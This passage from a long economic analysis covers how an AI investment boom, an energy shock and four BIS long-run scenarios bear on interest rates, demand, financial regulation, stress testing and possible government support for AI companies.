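If a central bank assumes the second column is true when the first is, it sets its rate a full point too low. Inflation builds, and cheap credit encourages more borrowing for data centres. If it makes the opposite mistake, it causes needless unemployment and discourages investment that would have raised supply. The last column weakens the argument that AI's productivity gains justify lower rates, since a higher r-star can cancel the benefit of extra capacity. Lenzu adds that r-star rises only temporarily if AI gives output a single boost, but permanently if AI permanently raises economic growth.

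The Federal Reserve faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted calls to raise rates early because he thought computers were increasing what the economy could produce. He was right about that, but the dotcom crash still followed.

Aldasoro and colleagues recommend changing rates gradually as new data arrive. That is sensible while a central bank is unsure which scenario it faces, but it would be poor advice in a bust, when rates may have to fall as quickly as they did in 2001.

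### The energy shock

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made the choice harder because it raised prices and reduced output at the same time. By June it had added about half a percentage point to global inflation. Raising rates does not increase the supply of oil, and during a shortage it makes people poorer still, so the usual advice is to "look through" a temporary rise in energy prices. The BIS economists accepted this "only up to a point". If the shock lasts, workers may demand higher wages to keep up with prices, and companies may raise prices again to cover those wages. This could happen sooner than usual because people still remember the high inflation that followed the pandemic.

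Higher rates could end the AI boom by cutting off its funding, but moderate increases add little to the cost of a data centre and are more likely to stop a family from buying a house. Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026) described a boom that the Fed cannot cool, while ordinary businesses bear the cost. Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) likewise suggested that higher rates might not solve the problem. The Fed could therefore raise rates several times with little effect on data centres, until one more increase made lenders unwilling to refinance a company such as CoreWeave.

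A bust would justify lower interest rates, but persistent energy inflation would leave less room to cut them. In the earlier example of an AI bust, lost investment and consumption together cost American producers about 1.4% of GDP. Under Taylor's rule, that loss implies a rate cut of 0.7 percentage points. If expensive oil raises inflation by half a point, the rule also implies an increase of 0.75 points, which roughly cancels the cut. The Federal Reserve could ignore the oil price and cut rates anyway, but only if people trusted it to bring inflation down later.

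### Four long-run scenarios

Chapter I of the June report also looks decades ahead. Its Box C uses a model by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who also built the BIS model of the AI investment race. In the model, AI can take over a growing share of tasks, and companies pay to automate another task only if they expect enough future sales. There are two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, and workers spend more of each extra dollar they receive. By changing how much AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer demand, the BIS economists produced four scenarios:

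| Scenario | Growth | Labour's share of income | r-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Holds up better than in the last two scenarios | Stays at its pre-AI level |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Holds up better than in the last two scenarios | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its pre-AI level |

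In the first scenario, AI is one more useful technology in an economy that still depends on human labour. In the second, growth rises modestly but permanently, which the BIS economists note has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, the economy would be 2.7 times its present size in 2060 instead of twice as large.

Faster growth may take a while to appear. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the years to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point.

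The third scenario draws on Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, who reviewed models in which machines can replace workers in nearly every job. In the simplest one, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each can produce. Suppose workers produce 60 units a year and machines produce 40, and the stock of machines grows by 10% a year because machines can build more machines:

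| | Now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' output | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machines' output | 40 | 104 | 698 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 37% | 8% |
| Growth rate | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Wages do not fall in this example, but they become a tiny share of the economy as it grows. If each generation of machines is also better than the last, growth keeps accelerating. The interest rate equals the return on a machine, which stays high because adding machines no longer requires adding workers to run them.

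In the demand bottleneck, automation stops because companies expect too few customers. Workers who lose their jobs to AI and do not find new ones spend less. Companies expect their market to shrink and decide that automating the next task is no longer worthwhile. Productivity growth slows even though the technology could do more, and r-star falls because companies have less reason to borrow.

### Can other spending replace workers' spending?

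aleximas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the problem with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners of capital who live on fish and coconuts. If machines did all the fishing and harvesting, the workers would have nothing to sell, and ten owners can eat only so much fish.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and spends $45,000 of it. AI takes over the job, and the $50,000 goes to the owners of the employer and the AI company, who spend $15,000 of it. Consumer spending falls by $30,000 and saving rises by the same amount. The economy avoids a shortfall in demand if somebody else spends that $30,000.

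Owners could spend more, but to fill the gap they would have to spend as freely as workers do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), cited in Box C, reaches a similar result for a single industry. In its illustrative example, owners would have to spend half of their labour-cost savings on the industry's own products, the same share of income that workers spend on them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also explain why companies would automate anyway. Suppose replacing a worker saves a company $10,000 after all costs but reduces the industry's sales by $17,500. With ten equal companies, a company that automates alone loses only $1,750 of those sales and comes out $8,250 ahead, so all ten automate and all end up worse off. But their model counts money that leaves the industry as lost, even if people spend it elsewhere. It also measures income in dollars, so it understates how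 much people gain when prices fall.

The consultancy Capital Economics bases an objection on lower prices. If AI replaces insurance brokers, the brokers have less to spend, but their former customers pay less for insurance and have more to spend on other things. Some of that spending will create new jobs. Economies have absorbed most earlier inventions this way, but it works less well if AI can do the new jobs too.

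Investment is the most important alternative to consumption. The $30,000 that owners save could pay for a data centre. Trammell and Korinek show that an economy of machines building machines can grow very fast and that, under standard assumptions about how people save, owners would save enough for this growth to continue. But their models assume that companies invest everything people save, which rules out a shortage of customers. In Box C, companies invest only if they expect to sell what the new machines produce. The disagreement is therefore about whether owners will eventually want to consume a vast output or will keep building regardless of consumption.

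Normally, lower interest rates would help by encouraging companies and households to borrow what others save. But central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. The BIS economists cite work by Fornaro and Wolf in which automation shifts so much income to high-saving owners that the economy gets stuck at this limit.

A country can make up for weak demand at home by exporting. South Korea, for example, can sell chips to Americans when Korean shoppers are cautious. But if workers everywhere lose income, no foreign market will be left to make up the difference.

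Redistribution is a stronger answer. A government that taxed $30,000 of the owners' savings and gave it to people who spent it all would restore the missing demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a universal basic income would not stop companies from automating too much, because it does not change what they gain by replacing a worker. It could still cure the demand bottleneck, where companies have too few customers. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek also prefers government spending and taxes to interest rates for dealing with a shortfall in demand caused by job losses.

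*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) estimates how often these offsets might fail, using 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the typical run, displaced workers find new work, but in about 14% of runs, demand falls short by more than 30%. That share depends on the range of assumptions the researchers chose to test, so it is not the probability of such a crisis.

### If some jobs still need people

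Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a different reason for slow growth. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the rest. A hospital with perfect AI diagnosis still needs people to turn patients in bed. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

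Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3 for σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At that value, infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth is projected to rise to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040 and become explosive by about 2060, provided that machines can eventually do every task.

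These results make the demand bottleneck look less likely, because workers keep their income as long as their work limits output. In the main version of the slower case, labour's share of income stays at around 63%. If people must always do some of the work, that share eventually rises towards 100%, because machines become so plentiful that only human work is scarce. Growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, but because of a shortage of workers rather than weak demand.

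The demand bottleneck therefore occurs only if AI replaces a large part of human work, owners save most of the proceeds without finding enough to invest in, and governments do nothing about the shortfall in demand. That could happen, but it is less likely than its inclusion as one of four scenarios suggests.

### Fast growth with low interest rates

Box C's other surprising claim is that r-star rises with transformative AI and falls only in the demand bottleneck. Standard theory supports this. In the simplest models, the interest rate is r = ρ + ηg, where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If η is 1, each extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by one percentage point.

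This formula leaves out risk. Wachter and Wachter also set η at 1 and expect long-run growth of about 7%, but find that the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. This is probably because such growth is very uncertain, so people pay more for safe assets and demand a higher return on shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with an even stronger effect, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero.

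*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) finds another reason for lower rates. AI moves income to owners who save more, and over time their saving pushes the interest rate down even as the economy gains productive capacity. A low neutral interest rate (r-star) would therefore not prove that demand for AI had dried up.

The scenarios are also hard to tell apart early on. R-star rises at first in three of the four, including the demand bottleneck. A central bank that assumed this rise was permanent could keep interest rates too high just as displaced workers were cutting their spending.

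## What regulators can see and do

The BIS economists gave regulators little more than a page of advice in the June report. They wanted countries to finish adopting the Basel III rules for banks, treat similar risks at banks and non-banks similarly, and collect much better data on private credit. Most of this advice would have been sensible even without an AI boom. Several of the measures mainly concern hedge funds that borrow to trade government bonds, and none directly limits how much a company can borrow to build a data centre.

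| Measure | What it does | What it would change in AI finance |
|---|---|---|
| Full Basel III | Makes banks fund more of their lending with their own capital | Protects banks that lend to AI companies and credit funds |
| Comparable rules for non-banks | Limits risks at funds and insurers as well as at banks | Could reach private credit, depending on the details |
| Minimum haircuts | Caps what investors can borrow against securities | Matters only where investors borrow against AI shares or bonds |
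| Stricter fund liquidity rules | Makes funds better able to repay departing investors | Helps private credit funds sold to savers |
| More central clearing | Puts a clearing house between the two sides of a trade | Very little, because private loans rarely trade |
| Detailed reporting | Shows supervisors who has lent to whom | Would reveal lenders that depend on the same AI company |

### Banks

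A bank's capital, mostly its shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under Basel III's standard method, a $1 billion loan to a neocloud without a credit rating needs about $105 million of capital. An unused $1 billion credit line needs only about $42 million, because the bank counts 40% of it until the borrower draws the money. If many AI companies and credit funds drew on their lines in a panic, their banks would need much more capital. Banks with plenty to spare could keep lending to other customers.

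Basel III also stops a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one group of connected borrowers. Two companies can count as connected if one gets at least half its income from the other, so a vehicle that relies on rent from Meta might count towards a bank's limit for Meta. But the rule applies to each bank separately, so twenty banks could stay within it while depending on the same tenant.

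Some countries have not fully adopted Basel III. Britain postponed most of its remaining rules to January 2027, and the United States had not settled its version when the June report came out. The BIS economists urged governments to resist calls for broad deregulation in the name of simplification.

### Hedge funds and government bonds

A haircut is the gap between the value of a security and what a lender will advance against it. With a 2% haircut, a hedge fund with $2 million of its own can hold $100 million of government bonds, and a 1% fall in their price costs it half its money. With a 5% haircut it can hold only $40 million, and the same fall costs it a fifth.

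A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It collects a deposit, called margin, from both, so one failure is less likely to bring down others. In September 2025 the Bank of England suggested more clearing and higher margins for trades in British government bonds but warned that such reforms would take time, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). American regulators adopted a clearing rule for government bonds in 2023 and later postponed it by a year.

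These measures would not help a neocloud that cannot pay its lenders, but they could stop an AI bust from spreading to government bonds. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026. Morningstar reported that the Bank of England believed hedge funds had made recent market moves worse by cutting their borrowing, though this had little effect on other markets. The Bank thought that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell government debt.

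Margin requirements can make price swings worse. Clearing houses ask for more margin when prices swing, and investors without enough cash may then have to sell.

### Funds that savers can leave

Fund liquidity rules are more relevant to AI lending. Suppose investors with a fifth of a $100 million credit fund want to leave, and the fund can sell its loans only at a 10% discount. To pay them $20 million, it has to sell loans worth $22.2 million. The remaining investors lose $2.2 million, almost 3% of their money, which gives them another reason to leave.

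A rule could make departing investors bear the loss when a fund sells loans to repay them. If the fund sold $20 million of loans for $18 million, it would pay them $18 million, and the remaining investors would lose nothing. Regulators can also require longer notice periods for withdrawals or make funds hold more cash. But most private credit funds already lock in their investors, so these rules would cover only a minority of the lending.

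The June report does not propose lending limits like those that many countries place on mortgages. A regulator could, for example, cap bank loans at 60% of the value of the chips that secure them, or require borrowers to repay within four years. The BIS economists came closest when they suggested that policy might need to "lean more firmly" against strong risk appetite and rising opacity, but they did not propose a particular tool.

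### What supervisors cannot see

The BIS economists called the data gaps a vulnerability in their own right. The European Central Bank (ECB) agreed in its *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), describing the gaps as particularly acute in private markets.

Regulators can miss risks that pass through chains of collateral. Suppose a private credit fund lends a neocloud $70 million against $100 million of chips, then borrows $42 million from a bank and pledges its loan to the neocloud as security. The bank's records show a cautious loan to a diversified fund. If the neocloud fails and the chips sell for $30 million, the bank is $12 million short unless the fund has other assets. Every pledge is legal, but the bank's supervisor may never learn that the bank's loan is ultimately backed by chips.

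Supervisors also struggle to find out who will ultimately bear a loss. Faisal writes that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. In many such deals, the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to cover the first losses. This protects the bank as long as those investors can pay. If they borrowed from another bank to make the investment, some of the risk has only moved to that bank.

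Lease guarantees are hard to assess because their terms matter as much as their size. A supervisor needs to know the cap on each guarantee, when the tenant can leave, and what else would go wrong at the same time. Overlapping ownership creates a different problem. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that circular financing makes underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

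Much of the missing information exists but is held in separate places. A bank supervisor can see the loan to the fund, an insurance supervisor can see an insurer's stake in the fund, and shareholders can read about the tenant's guarantees in its accounts. Somebody would have to combine these records, often across borders, to find a shared dependence on one tenant.

Avalos and colleagues could trace software companies that borrow from many funds at once because American business development companies disclose every loan. Extending this disclosure to other private credit funds, even confidentially, would probably do more to expose AI risks than the haircut and clearing proposals. American regulators adopted stricter confidential reporting for large private funds in 2024 but then repeatedly postponed it.

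### Accounting, insurance and credit ratings

The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the companies behind deals such as Meta's Hyperion project are ignoring a lesson of 2008 about moving risks off balance sheets. The comparison has some force, because in December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles that could no longer fund themselves.

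American accounting standard-setters changed the rules in response. The older test depended mainly on who would bear most of a vehicle's expected losses. A 2009 reform shifted the emphasis to control, and Meta leaves Hyperion's debt out of its accounts under this newer test. The new test made it harder for banks to hide vehicles they ran, but it may suit a tenant that guarantees much of a building's value and leaves formal control to its partner. Standard-setters could keep the test and still require companies to publish the cap, dates and triggers of each large guarantee.

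Securities regulators have little authority over vehicles that sell bonds only to large institutions, but they can press a listed tenant to explain its guarantees more clearly.

American insurance supervisors have gone further. Since 2025, insurers have had to show that investments they report as bonds work like bonds, and since 2026 supervisors have been able to challenge ratings that look too generous. These changes were not a response to AI, but they matter for data-centre debt because insurers buy a lot of it privately, sometimes with ratings the public cannot see.

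S&P's negative outlook for Meta suggests that rating agencies can still issue warnings when a company uses off-balance-sheet deals, though they can only adjust for obligations they know about.

### How other authorities see the risk

The Bank of England's view is now very close to the BIS's. In July its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, found that weaknesses in share prices, government debt and private credit had persisted or grown, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). By early November the committee thought linked shocks had become more likely, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). On 26 November the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought it was making stress more likely to spread.

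The ECB became more worried about AI during the year. In May, its main concerns were the war and government debt, and it did not consider private markets a systemic risk for the euro area. In November, AI valuations were among its three main concerns. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported the ECB's warning that cheaper AI models could undermine the earnings investors expect. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) noted that euro-area investors are also exposed through the bonds that AI companies sell in euros.

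| Authority | Main worry about AI | Where it is calmer |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, June | Overbuilding, rising debt and a possible credit freeze | Large, simultaneous falls in shares and credit are rare |
| Bank of England, November | Financing that could carry stress between markets | British banks are resilient and spillovers have been limited |
| ECB, November | High valuations and weaker non-banks | Euro-area banks have little direct exposure |
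| US Federal Reserve, November | Large leases, guarantees and purchase commitments | These are not directly comparable with debt |
| IMF, October | Disappointing AI profits and a fall in shares | Its main forecast has growth rising in 2027 |

The Federal Reserve's report also included a survey of market contacts, who named AI more often than any other risk, according to Faisal. The survey measures what investors worry about, not what the Fed expects to happen.

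The Financial Stability Board has focused more on private credit and borrowing by non-banks than on AI itself. In July 2025 it recommended measures on non-bank leverage, including minimum haircuts and central clearing, so the BIS economists were largely supporting an existing programme. The Board's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment could threaten financial stability in three ways: markets might overvalue the returns, profits might arrive late, or the public might lose trust in AI (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)).

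All these authorities worry more about non-banks than about banks. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) explains that, in the euro area, this is because banks are well placed to absorb shocks, while system-wide protections for non-banks are less developed. Confidence in European banks offers only limited reassurance, since most of the borrowers and many of the lenders are American.

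### Has anyone stress-tested an AI bust?

No authority appears to have published a test that traces the effects of an AI bust through all the main lenders. The IMF and OECD scenarios estimate the damage to economic growth, and the BIS model in the June report estimates the AI sector's own losses. None of them shows which banks, funds or insurers would run out of money.

Some stress tests cover parts of the problem. The Federal Reserve's yearly test of large banks assumes a deep recession in which share prices fall by around half. In 2025 it also tested large banks against heavy losses at non-banks and found that the banks could withstand them. In October 2025, IMF economists estimated that if non-banks drew all their credit lines and became riskier borrowers, capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at about 10% of American banks and 30% of European ones.

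The most relevant exercise may be the one the Bank of England began in December 2025. Banks and large private credit and private equity managers report how they would react to a severe downturn, and the Bank planned to publish the results in early 2027. Because the managers take part, the test can show whether several of them expect to sell the same assets or borrow from the same banks. However, the scenario is a general downturn, in which data centres would not necessarily do worse than other borrowers.

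In a proper AI test, supervisors would ask every lender how much it would lose if one named company, such as OpenAI or Oracle, stopped paying, and then add up the answers. They would need much of the data they now lack, which is another reason to collect it first.

### Would tighter rules do more harm than good?

Stricter rules could reduce useful investment, because higher capital requirements raise the cost of bank loans for hospitals and power stations as well as for speculative data centres. The Bank of England has been moving towards looser capital rules. In December 2025 it lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%, to make lending easier from 2027, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported. In November 2026 it proposed a further cut of 0.3 percentage points, on the same day as its warning about AI financing.

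If a capital requirement falls from 13% to 12.7%, the same capital supports about 2.4% more risk-weighted lending. Faisal put the extra lending capacity at around £100 billion, while Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) put it at £175 billion, perhaps because the figures cover different parts of the capital review.

The cut is somewhat at odds with the BIS's advice to preserve banks' defences, but it is small, and the Bank of England has kept a separate 2% buffer that it can release in a crisis. Releasing it would let a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets absorb £2 billion of losses without having to cut its lending. The Federal Reserve has a similar tool but has never used it, even though most AI lending is American.

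Bank capital rules can also push lending further from regulators' view. A bank that lends $1 billion directly to medium-sized companies needs about $105 million of capital. If it lends the same amount to credit funds, with first claim on the funds' loans, it may need only about $21 million. The lower requirement is partly justified, because the funds' investors lose money before the bank does. But it also gives banks a reason to lend to funds instead of companies, and raising the requirement for direct lending would strengthen that reason.

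The BIS proposes treating similar risks alike, whichever type of institution holds them. That is right in principle but difficult in practice, because a closed fund with little debt does not need the same capital as a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Reporting rules avoid most of this problem. Complying with them costs money, but it does not stop a fund from making a good loan.

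A third worry is that investors will expect the government to rescue any fund it supervises closely. Yet central banks have already rescued markets full of lightly regulated investors, as they did in March 2020, so investors may expect help whether or not regulators act beforehand. Frank Smets, the BIS's acting chief economist, warned in the press release that such rescues can weaken discipline in markets and in public finances. Larger safety margins would make a rescue less likely.

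### Should governments support AI companies?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

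Governments already help the industry in other ways. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and it also lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. OpenAI had asked for more help, including the extension of a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

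Supporters of public help argue that AI matters for national security and that private lenders ignore some of its benefits to the country. This is a better argument for funding power lines and research, which many companies can use, than for guaranteeing one company's debts. If a government guaranteed $10 billion of a neocloud's loans and this cut the interest rate from 12% to 5%, the company would save $700 million a year. If the company had a 10% chance of defaulting each year, and 60% of the money would be lost in a default, taxpayers would take on an expected cost of $600 million a year. They would also probably have to pay during a recession, when tax revenue was falling.

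Sacks's argument works if OpenAI alone fails, but it is weaker in a bust, when OpenAI's rivals might be short of money too. The Federal Reserve could not lend to just one troubled company, because American law has required its emergency lending to be open to a broad group of borrowers since 2010. A rescue of a single AI lab would therefore probably need money from Congress.

The Fed could still support the bond market as a whole. In March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and spreads fell long before it had bought many. It eventually held only about $14 billion. The Fed generally bought an individual company's bonds only if the company had an investment-grade rating before the crisis. On the same terms, Oracle's present rating would qualify by a single notch and CoreWeave's would not.

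Governments can also keep AI services running without protecting the people who financed them. In an American bankruptcy, a company can usually keep operating while a court decides who gets what, and new lenders can be paid before the old ones. A hospital that relies on the company's AI model could keep using it while shareholders lost everything and bondholders took over the data centres. That would be harder if the company ran out of cash within days, so a government worried about essential services might prepare a short-term loan with first claim on the company's assets.
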